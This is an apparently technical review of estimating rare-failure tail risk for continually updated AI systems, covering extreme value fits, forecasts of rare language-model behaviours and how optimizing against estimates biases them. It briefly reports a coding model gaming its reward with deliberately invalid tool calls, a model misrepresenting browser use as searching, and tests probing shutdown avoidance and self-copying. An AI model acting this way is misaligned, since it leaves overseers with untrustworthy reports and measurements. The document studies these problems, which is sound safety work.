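# Tail-Risk Estimates for AI Systems That Keep Learning

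## What a tail-risk estimate is and what it assumes

A tail-risk estimate quantifies the rare, worst outcomes of a process, giving either the probability of an outcome beyond a stated size or the size of an outcome with a stated rarity. Banks, insurers and flood engineers rely on these estimates. Much of the mathematics comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that justifies extrapolating a distribution's tail beyond the largest values yet observed. The theory dates from the 1920s, but its use on AI systems is recent. De Carvalho and Richards (2026), in *Bridging Heavy Tails and Artificial Intelligence*, reckon that nearly a century passed before serious work connecting the two fields began.

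AI developers need the theory because they run their systems far more often than they can test them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that if a model answers a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the model will produce about one harmful answer a day. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine a chat model that refuses harmful requests except on about one prompt in a hundred million. Testers who try a million prompts would probably miss the failure, but it would occur about a hundred times in ten billion deployment prompts.

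A test of this kind measures one version of an agent, and the agent then changes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor first runs each candidate through a suite of evaluations to check for significant regressions. At that pace, a tail estimate made in the morning would describe a model that Cursor had replaced by evening. The estimate might still be roughly right if training had not affected the rare failures. It is more doubtful if the model had been trained against the estimate itself. The central question about such systems is whether a policy that optimizes against its own tail estimates shifts the distribution of costs enough to invalidate them.

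### Costs, policies and measures of the tail

A cost is a number for how badly one episode or task turned out, with higher meaning worse. It need not be money. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses response length as one of its measures, because runaway responses waste computing power. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards and penalties, the cost of an episode is usually the sum of the costs of its steps, with later steps given less weight.

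The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) defines it formally as a map from each state of the world to a probability distribution over actions. For a language-model agent, the policy includes the weights and any memory, prompts and tools that shape the choice. An update is any change to these, or to the surrounding code, that can alter the policy. A frozen version is a saved copy of the agent that no longer learns, so that testers can run it again.

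A policy's tail risk depends on both the policy and the tasks it receives. Eshra and colleagues therefore treat a tail probability as a property of a model and a prompt distribution together. Their estimates for the same model varied substantially when they changed the prompt distribution.

Three measures of the tail recur. The first two are based on quantiles. The quantile of cost at level α is the smallest value that the cost stays at or below with probability at least α. Value at risk (VaR) is the quantile at a high level, such as 0.999. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the episodes at or beyond the VaR. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, consider VaR most useful where there is a clear failure state, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. However, VaR does not show how large the costs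 beyond it are. If the worst episodes cost 51 for one agent and 5,000 for another, both agents can have a VaR of 50, but CVaR distinguishes them.

The remaining measure, the return level, comes from hydrology. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (Belzile and Davison, 2020) defines the T-year return level as the value that a year's maximum exceeds with probability 1/T. For an agent that works in episodes, the counterpart is the cost that one episode in m exceeds, which is the VaR at level 1 − 1/m. If episodes are independent, a run of 100,000 has about a 63% chance of at least one cost above the 1-in-100,000 level and about a 26% chance of two or more, so that level is not a ceiling for the run, though it is easily misread as one.

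These quantities are hard to estimate by sorting the observed costs and reading off the largest, because a sample contains few extreme costs. If an episode exceeds a given cost with probability p, then N independent episodes will include Np such episodes on average, so 10,000 episodes contain an average of 0.1 events that have a 1-in-100,000 chance per episode. Tangri and Calliess show that estimators that count violations, and those that average the costs beyond the VaR, both become unstable as the permitted probability of violation shrinks. This makes it appealing to fit a curve to the moderately bad costs and extend it to the extreme ones.

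### The two standard fits

One method divides the data into long blocks, such as years, and keeps only the largest value in each. Under mild conditions the distribution of that maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches a single family as the blocks grow longer, whatever the original distribution looked like. This is the generalized extreme value distribution, or GEV, which climate scientists commonly fit to annual extremes of rain and heat. The probability that a block's maximum is at most y is

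$$G(y)=\exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{y-\mu}{\psi}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

wherever the square bracket is positive. The location μ and the scale ψ set where the maxima sit and how widely they spread, and ξ is the shape parameter. Setting G(y) equal to 1 − 1/T and solving for y gives the T-block return level, as Youngman (2020), in *evgam*, does for annual maxima:

$$z_T=\mu+\frac{\psi}{\xi}\left\{\left[-\log\left(1-\tfrac{1}{T}\right)\right]^{-\xi}-1\right\}$$

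Keeping one value per block wastes data, since the second-worst day of a terrible year may be worse than the worst day of a mild one. The other method therefore keeps every exceedance, meaning every cost Y above a high threshold u, and models the excess Y − u. As u rises, the distribution of the excess approaches the generalized Pareto distribution, or GPD:

$$\Pr(Y-u\le x\mid Y>u)=1-\left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

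Here σ is a scale that depends on the threshold. The shape ξ is the same as in the matching GEV. When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes 1 − exp(−x/σ).

The shape parameter ξ determines how the tail falls off. If ξ is negative, the tail is bounded, and no excess can be larger than −σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially, and if ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and falls off only as a power of the cost. When ξ is 1 or more, the average cost is infinite, and *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021) notes that the CVaR is then infinite too.

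To get from the GPD to a rare cost, let ζ be the share of episodes with costs above u. The probability of a cost above some higher value q is ζ times the GPD's probability of an excess larger than q − u. Setting that product equal to a small probability p and solving for q gives the VaR at level 1 − p:

$$q=u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\zeta}{p}\right)^{\xi}-1\right]$$

The CVaR follows from a convenient property of the GPD. Above any higher threshold q the excesses again follow a GPD, with the same shape and with scale σ + ξ(q − u). The mean of a GPD is its scale divided by 1 − ξ, provided ξ is below 1, so

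$$\mathrm{CVaR}=q+\frac{\sigma+\xi(q-u)}{1-\xi}$$

The simplest versions of both fits assume that the data are independent draws from one distribution, so the process must be stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time. Danielsson (2025) includes this condition in the main theorem itself in his course slides, *Financial Risk Forecasting*. Belzile and Davison (2026) review more than forty ways to pick u in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, and they name non-stationarity and the clustering of exceedances as the most common complications in practice.

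An agent can easily violate both conditions. If it keeps a memory between tasks, one bad episode may lead to another, and a user who repeats a troublesome request will produce a run of high costs that carries little more information than a single one. Statisticians can correct for such clusters, as Youngman does by multiplying ζ in the return-level formula by the extremal index, a factor between 0 and 1. They handle non-stationarity by letting the parameters depend on a covariate, a measured quantity such as global temperature or an agent's training step. This works only if a known covariate tracks the change.

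### A worked example

Policy A, an invented agent, has costs above 10 in 2% of episodes, and a GPD with scale 2 and shape 0.2 describes the excesses. For the 1-in-100,000 cost, ζ/p is 0.02/0.00001, or 2,000. Raising 2,000 to the power 0.2 gives 4.573, so the formula gives 10 + (2/0.2)(4.573 − 1), or about 45.7. If the shape is 0.4 instead, the result is about 109.6. The table adds two lower shapes.

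| Shape | 1-in-1,000 cost | 1-in-100,000 cost | Average cost beyond the 1-in-100,000 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 14.5 | 17.8 | 18.2 |
| 0 | 16.0 | 25.2 | 27.2 |
| 0.2 (policy A) | 18.2 | 45.7 | 57.2 |
| 0.4 | 21.6 | 109.6 | 179.3 |

At the 1-in-1,000 level, which a test of a few thousand episodes can reach, shape parameters of 0.2 and 0.4 imply costs that differ by only 3.4. At the 1-in-100,000 level, they differ by 64. The shape parameter matters more at that level than any other input. For example, if twice as many episodes exceeded a cost of 10, policy A's 1-in-100,000 cost would rise only from 45.7 to 52.5.

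A test with few exceedances estimates the shape imprecisely. In large samples, the standard error of the usual maximum-likelihood estimate is about (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of exceedances. For policy A, a test of 5,000 episodes would give about 100 exceedances and a standard error of 0.12. The 95% interval would then run from roughly −0.04 to 0.44, which includes the shape of 0.4 as well as negative shapes, for which the tail has a hard upper limit. With the scale held at 2, the ends of that interval give 1-in-100,000 costs of about 23 and 131. Errors in the shape and scale partly offset each other, so a full calculation would give somewhat different limits. Cutting the standard error to 0.02 would take about 3,600 exceedances, or 180,000 episodes, and a test that large would probably include one or two 1-in-100,000 costs anyway.

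Estimates from small samples also tend to understate the risk. In simulations, Belzile and Davison found that GPD estimates of the shape parameter are too low on average, and that extrapolating far into the tail from such a fit tends to understate extreme events.

### Too little data, a changed environment, a changed system

Even if policy A never changed, its estimate could be wrong because the test was too short. A short rainfall record contributed to a similar error in coastal Venezuela, where about 911 mm of rain fell in three days in December 1999 and landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people. An analysis of annual maxima up to 1998, which Belzile and Davison recount, had implied that such an event would occur about once in 18 million years. More sophisticated models of the same rainfall gave much more reasonable figures, so the lack of data was not the only problem, but it had made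 a poor model look acceptable.

With AI systems, the sample may miss an entire kind of failure. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Extrapolating from common failures cannot help if they carry no information about the rare kind. More testing of the frozen version can help, at least in principle, because the system does not change during testing.

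When the environment changes, the policy stays the same, but new users, new tools or a new season alter the tasks it handles. More data from the old environment would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Angell and colleagues found that even small, innocent rewordings of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

The test environment can also differ from the real one from the start. Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to forecast how often it would misbehave in use, and fixed their forecasts before looking at the measured rates. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the measured rate was 35.2. They could trace the cause because they also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations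 from its own deployment. They attributed most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and little of it to a shift in what users were asking. The study forecast how often a behaviour occurs and did not fit a tail, but a tail estimate from the same simulation would have been affected by the same differences.

In a changed system, the tasks stay the same but an update alters the policy. Much learning doesn't take the tail estimate into account. For example, Cursor trains Composer on signals such as whether users keep its edits, and that objective doesn't include a fitted 1-in-100,000 cost. The training can still raise or lower the tail risk as a side effect. The old estimate is then out of date, and testing the new version gives a new estimate with the usual errors.

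Learning that targets the estimate is harder to deal with. Tangri and Calliess train agents to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the estimated risk of a cost above a limit below a set probability. Schwarzer and Niekum go further and train to minimize the error of a tail forecast. In both cases the estimate helps determine the policy, so its errors are no longer random with respect to the policy. Suppose a developer compares many candidate policies and keeps the one with the lowest estimated tail risk. This favours policies with light tails, but also policies whose few test episodes happened to go well or whose particular way of failing the estimator misses. Tangri and Calliess recognize this danger and use a deliberately cautious bound, partly so that a policy that passes only because of estimation error may still be safe.

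Cursor trained its model Composer against a faulty measurement, though the measurement was a reward and not a tail estimate. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model made an invalid tool call. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then brought no penalty. Had Cursor estimated tail risk from the same filtered data, the estimate would have fallen while users saw no improvement. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

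Economists and computer scientists call a prediction or threshold performative if using it changes the distribution it describes. A tail estimate becomes performative once a developer uses it in training as a penalty or a limit. Retesting the resulting version on fresh episodes will expose some of the error, but if the developer uses the new estimate in the next round of training, it becomes a target as well.

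## Estimating the tail of one fixed version

The tail of a frozen version is a fixed quantity that testers can estimate and check. They first specify the behaviour and the unit of use, choose a continuous risk score and draw test cases from the expected use. They then fit the upper tail of the scores, extrapolate to the scale of deployment and compare the result with held-out data. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applied this procedure to Anthropic's Claude models, and several studies from 2026 build on or test this method.

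### The behaviour, the unit and the score

Naming a behaviour means giving a rule for telling whether a given output shows it. In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues counted an output as showing the behaviour if it revealed a key fact about one of 10 dangerous chemicals or 9 biological hazards.

The unit is whatever the developer uses to count deployment, such as messages, conversations or whole tasks. Estimates for different units are not interchangeable, because if each message has an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of a failure, a conversation of 20 messages has a chance of about 1 in 5,000. Whether failures are independent also depends on the unit. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes its next n tasks without failure, when the tasks are drawn independently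 from the expected use. A typical justification for assuming independence is that the system's memory resets between tasks. For an agent that keeps its memory, the unit may have to be all the work between resets.

Pass-or-fail results give little information about rare failures. If 1,000 independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a test of a million school maths problems produced no failures, but the upper limit on the failure rate was still 5.3 per million.

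Jones and colleagues therefore score each query by its elicitation probability, the probability that an output sampled for that query shows the behaviour. Two queries that the model refused in testing can have very different scores, say one in a thousand and one in a billion. Many requests that a model refuses still have a small probability of compliance. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. When the model took the most probable token at each step, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

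Sampling that often takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly used a shortcut. A language model assigns a probability to every next token, and a single pass through the model gives the probability of any fixed sentence. They wrote one target sentence for each substance and computed the probability of that sentence, or of its key word given the words before it. The shortcut leaves out every other wording of the same information, so they also ran a smaller experiment with repeated sampling.

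### Test cases from the expected use

For each substance, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals to write 100,000 queries, then removed those that already contained the key word. They drew both the evaluation sets and the simulated deployments from this pool, so the two had the same distribution.

A developer with a real product has to sample real use. Williams and colleagues took random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept everything up to that message and had the new model write the next reply. This also made it harder for the model to recognize that it was being tested. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, but almost all of the traditional test cases. Outsiders can replay public conversations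 instead, but their forecasts are less accurate. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and by a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data.

Replay only counts failures, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Artificial prompts can also be used to compare models. Eshra and colleagues generate them by turning random numbers into strings of tokens, which gives a reproducible distribution. They describe the resulting probabilities as controlled reference measures, not as estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in deployment.

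### Fitting and extending the line

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Q(n) is a return level for elicitation probability instead of cost. An evaluation of 1,000 queries gives a rough value for Q(1,000), but a deployment of 100,000 queries requires Q(100,000).

Elicitation probabilities can span many orders of magnitude, which suggests plotting their logarithms. However, a rising straight line in log p would eventually pass zero and imply a probability above 1. Jones and colleagues take a second logarithm to avoid this:

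$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

This score rises with p and can take any value from minus to plus infinity, so every point on a line in ψ corresponds to a valid probability. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that in the upper tail

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

with a negative slope a. Jones and colleagues fit a and b by ordinary least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Setting S equal to 1/n and solving for the score gives the forecast, which they then convert back to a probability:

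$$Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad Q(n)=\exp\left(-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}\right)$$

Suppose the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ for one query in 100 and 10⁻⁵ for one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies the exponent by 5/6. The forecast is about 10^−4.2 for one query in 10,000 and 10^−3.5, or 0.00034, for one in 100,000. With 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores cover only the range from about one in 100 to one in 1,000, so the line is fitted to one tenfold range and extended across two more.

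A straight line in log S is an exponential tail, which is the GPD with its shape parameter fixed at zero. Jones and colleagues justify this choice with extreme value theory, since the maxima of many distributions approach the Gumbel distribution, which is the GEV with shape zero. They also draw an analogy with the power laws that relate a language model's training loss to computing power. Neither argument guarantees a shape of zero for a particular model and behaviour. But estimating the shape from ten scores would hardly be better, because the standard error would be about 0.3.

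From the line they forecast three measures of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment queries, and the forecast is Q(n).
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ, such as 0.5. To forecast it, they find the n at which Q(n) equals τ and take 1/n.
- Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one output shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once. For elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They simulate it by drawing most of the probabilities from the evaluation data and the highest ones from the line.

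These measures can differ sharply. If each of 100,000 queries had an elicitation probability of 0.00003, the worst-query risk would be 0.00003 and the behaviour frequency at a threshold of 0.5 would be zero, but the aggregate risk would be 95%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested worst-query forecasts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. They split the pool into non-overlapping evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Their baseline, the log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average absolute error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of 10.

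| Forecast by Jones and colleagues | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

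An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The errors varied widely, with 72% of the worst-query forecasts within a factor of 10. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the 1.7 average, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer with a single forecast would not know which group it belonged to, and the method gives no uncertainty interval.

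The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, so its errors were more often on the safe side. It also improved more with extra data. With 100 evaluation queries and 10,000 deployment queries, the error was 2.15 for the line and 2.10 for the baseline. With 1,000 and 90,000, it was 1.2 for the line and 2.5 for the baseline.

Whether a bias towards overestimates is useful depends on how harmful each kind of error is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a scoring rule with an adjustable penalty. The score adds up the errors between the estimate and the true probability, weighting each intermediate probability t by (t + ε)^−α. When α is above 1.5, underestimating by a given factor is penalized more than overestimating by that factor. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite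 when the estimate is zero. On small transformer models, the paper's own estimator often beat the strongest alternative when both kinds of error were penalized about equally. The alternative, which tended to overestimate, could do better when underestimates were penalized much more.

The repeated-sampling experiment came closer to the risk developers care about, because it counted any output containing the key word. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 outputs for each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and made forecasts for up to 10,000 queries. The average log error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest probability in the evaluation set. When the highest probability was below 0.5 in evaluation but above it in deployment, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

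For misaligned actions, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. This format probably partly explains why the worst-query errors in the table are small, since the probability of one of two options is rarely tiny. When no system prompt in the evaluation had raised that probability above 0.5, the errors rose to 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the baseline. They warn that the answers might not match the model's behaviour on open-ended tasks.

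These deployments were at most about a thousand times as large as the evaluation, because checking a forecast for a much larger one would require generating all of its queries. The paper expects the line to extend to billions of queries, but does not test this. Results on other data are less favourable. Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested on real user prompts marked as toxic.

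### Cheaper scores

Several follow-up papers from 2026 reduce the compute needed to measure the elicitation probability. Angell and colleagues replace the fixed target sentence with a judge model that detects harmful answers in any wording. They alter the target model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for this by counting each harmful answer o as p(o)/q(o) instead of 1, where p(o) and q(o) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give that answer. The average over all sampled answers is an unbiased estimate of the original model's probability of giving a harmful answer. This technique, known as importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from direct sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights.

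They also used these estimates to predict the worst-case risk on unseen queries, and the predictions were accurate. The test was fairly easy, however. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and randomly assigned 30% to the evaluation set and 70% to the deployment set. Almost every request therefore appeared in both sets in different words, and the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set.

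Altering the model can also hide failures. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a related method that mixes the target model with a second model and extrapolates from the mixtures. A commenter pointed out that the two models might insult people with different words. Mixing in more of the second model would then make that model's usual insults more likely but not the target's, and the estimate would be too low. Importance sampling is correct on average, but with few samples its estimate can also be too low if the altered model seldom fails in the way the original does.

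Eshra and colleagues approach the rare event in stages, without altering the model. At each stage, they keep the prompts that produce the most severe responses and search nearby for prompts that produce worse ones. They then multiply the conditional probabilities of the stages. Five stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each would give 1 in 100,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations and only the model's responses, so they could include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

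### How a rare failure mode escapes

Better scores do not help if the test contains none of the tasks that cause the worst failures. Suppose that one task in 20,000 belongs to an unusual kind on which the model fails half the time, while the scores on all other tasks follow the line in the earlier example. The probability that a test of 1,000 tasks contains none of the unusual kind is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000}\approx 0.951$$

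and the probability that a deployment of 100,000 tasks contains at least one is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000}\approx 0.993$$

If the tasks are independent, both happen about 94% of the time. The forecast for the worst of the 100,000 tasks would then be about 0.00034, but the true value would be 0.5, roughly 1,500 times as high. On average, deployment would include five tasks of the unusual kind, and the system would fail on 2.5 of them.

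Checking against held-out data might not reveal the problem, since a held-out set of 10,000 tasks would contain none of the unusual kind about 61% of the time. The set would need about 60,000 tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one. The line uses ten scores, and the set would need 200,000 tasks to include ten of the unusual kind on average.

Testers who suspect that a particular kind of task causes failures can include more of it and reduce its weight in the estimate accordingly. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions of their method, but add that it would not be enough for failures that depend on a model's new abilities or tools if old conversations don't use them.

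### The assumptions that an update breaks

Even a forecast that has passed a held-out check assumes that the model is the same in testing and in use, because an elicitation probability depends on both the query and the model. After an update, every query has a new elicitation probability, and the ten queries that determined the line may no longer be the ten riskiest. The old scores may still carry information about the new version, but only if something is known about how the two versions are related.

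The queries must also come from the same distribution in testing and in use. Jones and colleagues assume this and do not study what happens when it fails, though they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may take a more capable model into new settings. An update can therefore break both assumptions by changing the model's answers and, as a result, what people ask it.

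It can also be hard to tell whether a deployed system has stayed the same. Across the GPT-5 series, Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in misbehaviour rates within one model's deployment was greater than the median variation between successive models. They caution that OpenAI was changing system prompts and making other adjustments during those deployments. Since prompt changes are also updates, a model that keeps the same name for months may not be one fixed version.

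## How minimizing an estimated tail changes the real one

In theory, minimizing a policy's estimated tail risk can make the estimate badly wrong, even if it was initially unbiased. Choosing the policy with the lowest estimate tends to select one whose estimate is too low by chance. The chosen policy can also have a different loss distribution, with fewer moderate failures but worse extreme ones. Neither effect is inevitable, and refitting the tail after each update sometimes corrects the estimate.

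### Estimation error and shift

Each policy produces its own cost distribution F. Let R(F) be a tail measure of that distribution, such as the CVaR. A developer estimates the measure from the old policy's costs, updates the policy and keeps using the old estimate. The resulting error is

$$R(F_{\text{new}})-\hat R_{\text{old}}=\left[R(F_{\text{old}})-\hat R_{\text{old}}\right]+\left[R(F_{\text{new}})-R(F_{\text{old}})\right]$$

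The left-hand bracket is the estimation error on the old distribution, which more data from the old policy would reduce. The right-hand bracket is the shift from the old distribution to the new one.

This section adapts a decomposition from *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of models whose predictions influence the data they later encounter. The survey splits a new model's loss after deployment into its loss on the data that the current model produces and the change in loss when deploying the new model changes the data. A model can therefore achieve a low loss by learning to do well on current data or by steering the data towards a distribution that is easier to predict.

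For an agent, the shift includes its new behaviour on old tasks, which a developer can measure before release by replaying those tasks. It also includes any change in the tasks users bring, which the developer can observe only after release.

Even a small shift can greatly change the tail. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded this line of theory, measures shifts by the Wasserstein-1 distance. For costs, this is the smallest average change per episode that would turn one distribution into the other. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (2023) shows that, for costs within a fixed range, a shift of size c can change the CVaR, the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, by as much as c/α. An update that adds 0.05 to the average cost could add 5 to the 99% CVaR if the whole increase fell on the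 worst 1% of episodes. If costs can go that high, it could add up to 5,000 to the average cost of the worst 1 in 100,000.

The estimation error grows similarly, and *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) bounds it using the same distance, measured between the sample and the true distribution.

### Choosing the lowest estimate

Suppose a developer trains 20 policies that all have a true 1-in-100,000 cost of 50. Each estimate of that cost has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 10, and the developer keeps the policy with the lowest estimate. The lowest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages −1.87, so the chosen policy's estimate averages about 31.3, which is 18.7 below the true value.

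Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that when people choose the option with the best estimate, they should expect the result to be worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The bias grows with the number of options compared. With the same errors as in the example, it would be about 8.5 for 3 policies, 25 for 100 and 32 for 1,000.

A pass mark is vulnerable in the same way. If the developer accepts only policies with an estimate below 40, each of the 20 policies has a 16% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 97%.

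The bias among 20 policies is 18.7 if their errors are independent. But successive versions from one training run resemble each other, and the developer may test them all on the same tasks, so their errors will often be similar. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.75, the bias would fall to about 9.3. Counting every version in a training run as a separate candidate would therefore exaggerate the bias.

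The bias also shrinks when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for a choice among three options after finding a simulation error that had made the bias look too small. The bias is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error when the three true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart (the original paper had 0.22), and 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart. At a separation of one standard deviation, people would pick the best option 73% of the time, so a choice can usually be right even though its estimate is too optimistic.

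Selection can reduce the true risk too, but by less than it reduces the estimate. Suppose the true levels of the 20 policies are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and the estimation errors still have a standard deviation of 10. The lowest estimate then averages 29.1, which is 20.9 below the mean, while the true level of that policy averages 45.8, which is only 4.2 below it.

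Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what the developer would have expected before testing. In this example, it would multiply each estimate's distance from 50 by 0.2 and remove the bias. But the developer needs to know how much the true levels vary, which is hard to establish for rare failures.

Developers can also remove the bias by choosing a policy with one set of tests and evaluating it with another. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared corrections of this kind for randomized experiments. Cross-fitting, which uses separate data for choosing and evaluation, worked best when the options were similar, but the uncorrected estimate worked best when they were very different.

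### Minimizing the CVaR of a portfolio

In the finance working paper *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization* (2009; published in a journal in 2011 as *Conditional value-at-risk in portfolio optimization*), Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn directly tested what happens when people minimize an estimated tail. They simulated investments in five stock indices. In each of 50 simulations, they generated a history of monthly returns, found the portfolio with the lowest 99% CVaR in that history and computed its true CVaR from the model that generated the returns. In one model, returns were normally distributed. The other two added a market-wide crash in about 5% of months, with losses that had an exponential tail in one model and a power-law tail in the other.

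The table gives the range of results across the 50 simulations, as a percentage of the investment lost in a month.

| Simulated market | Months of data | Estimated CVaR of the chosen portfolio | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 1.7–3.8 | 4.7–7.2 |
| Normal | 400 | 3.8–5.0 | 4.6–5.6 |
| Exponential crashes | 50 | 1.9–47.1 | 22.0–111.2 |
| Exponential crashes | 400 | 12.4–34.4 | 21.9–28.8 |
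| Power-law crashes | 50 | 2.6–6.9 | 10.4–27.6 |
| Power-law crashes | 400 | 5.6–9.5 | 9.9–11.8 |

Losses above 100% were possible because the portfolios could include short positions. In the power-law market, the highest estimate was below the lowest true value even with 400 months of data. In the normal market, estimates for randomly drawn portfolios were only slightly too low, and optimization made the underestimation worse.

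With 50 months of data, the estimated 99% CVaR is the loss in the worst month. Minimizing it means finding the portfolio that lost the least in its worst month of that history, which may have little to do with how it would perform in other bad months.

Lim and colleagues also tried minimizing the variance of returns, which is easier to estimate. In the normal market with 50 months of data, this did better than minimizing the CVaR itself, giving true CVaRs of 4.7% to 5.6%. In the power-law market with 400 months, minimizing the CVaR did better, giving true CVaRs of 9.9% to 11.8%, compared with 9.8% to 15.8% for minimizing the variance. A developer with few tests might therefore reduce the real tail risk more by training against a quantity that is easier to estimate, provided that it rises and falls with the tail risk.

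Another response is to account for uncertainty in the estimate when choosing. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single estimated distribution with a set of plausible ones and uses a decision rule that considers the whole set. This makes an option less attractive when its estimated risk is low only by luck, but we shouldn't expect it to help with a kind of failure that none of the plausible distributions includes.

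### Moving risk into the far tail

Selection bias would disappear if the developer could measure the chosen tail statistic perfectly. Even then, the far tail could get worse, because a policy can improve at one level of rarity and deteriorate at another.

Suppose an update turns policy A, from the earlier worked example, into policy B, which has costs above 10 in 1% of episodes instead of 2%. The scale is still 2, but the shape rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

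| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a cost above 10 | 2% | 1% |
| 99% CVaR | 14.4 | 13.3 |
| 1-in-1,000 cost | 18.2 | 17.6 |
| 99.9% CVaR | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| 1-in-100,000 cost | 45.7 | 84.2 |
| Average cost beyond the 1-in-100,000 cost | 57.2 | 137.1 |

A developer who minimizes the 99% CVaR will prefer policy B, even with perfect estimates. Both policies exceed a cost of about 19.7 roughly once in 1,480 episodes. Policy B is less likely than policy A to exceed lower costs but more likely to exceed higher ones, and the gap widens quickly as the cost rises. Policy A exceeds a cost of 100 about once in 5 million episodes, compared with about once in 157,000 for policy B.

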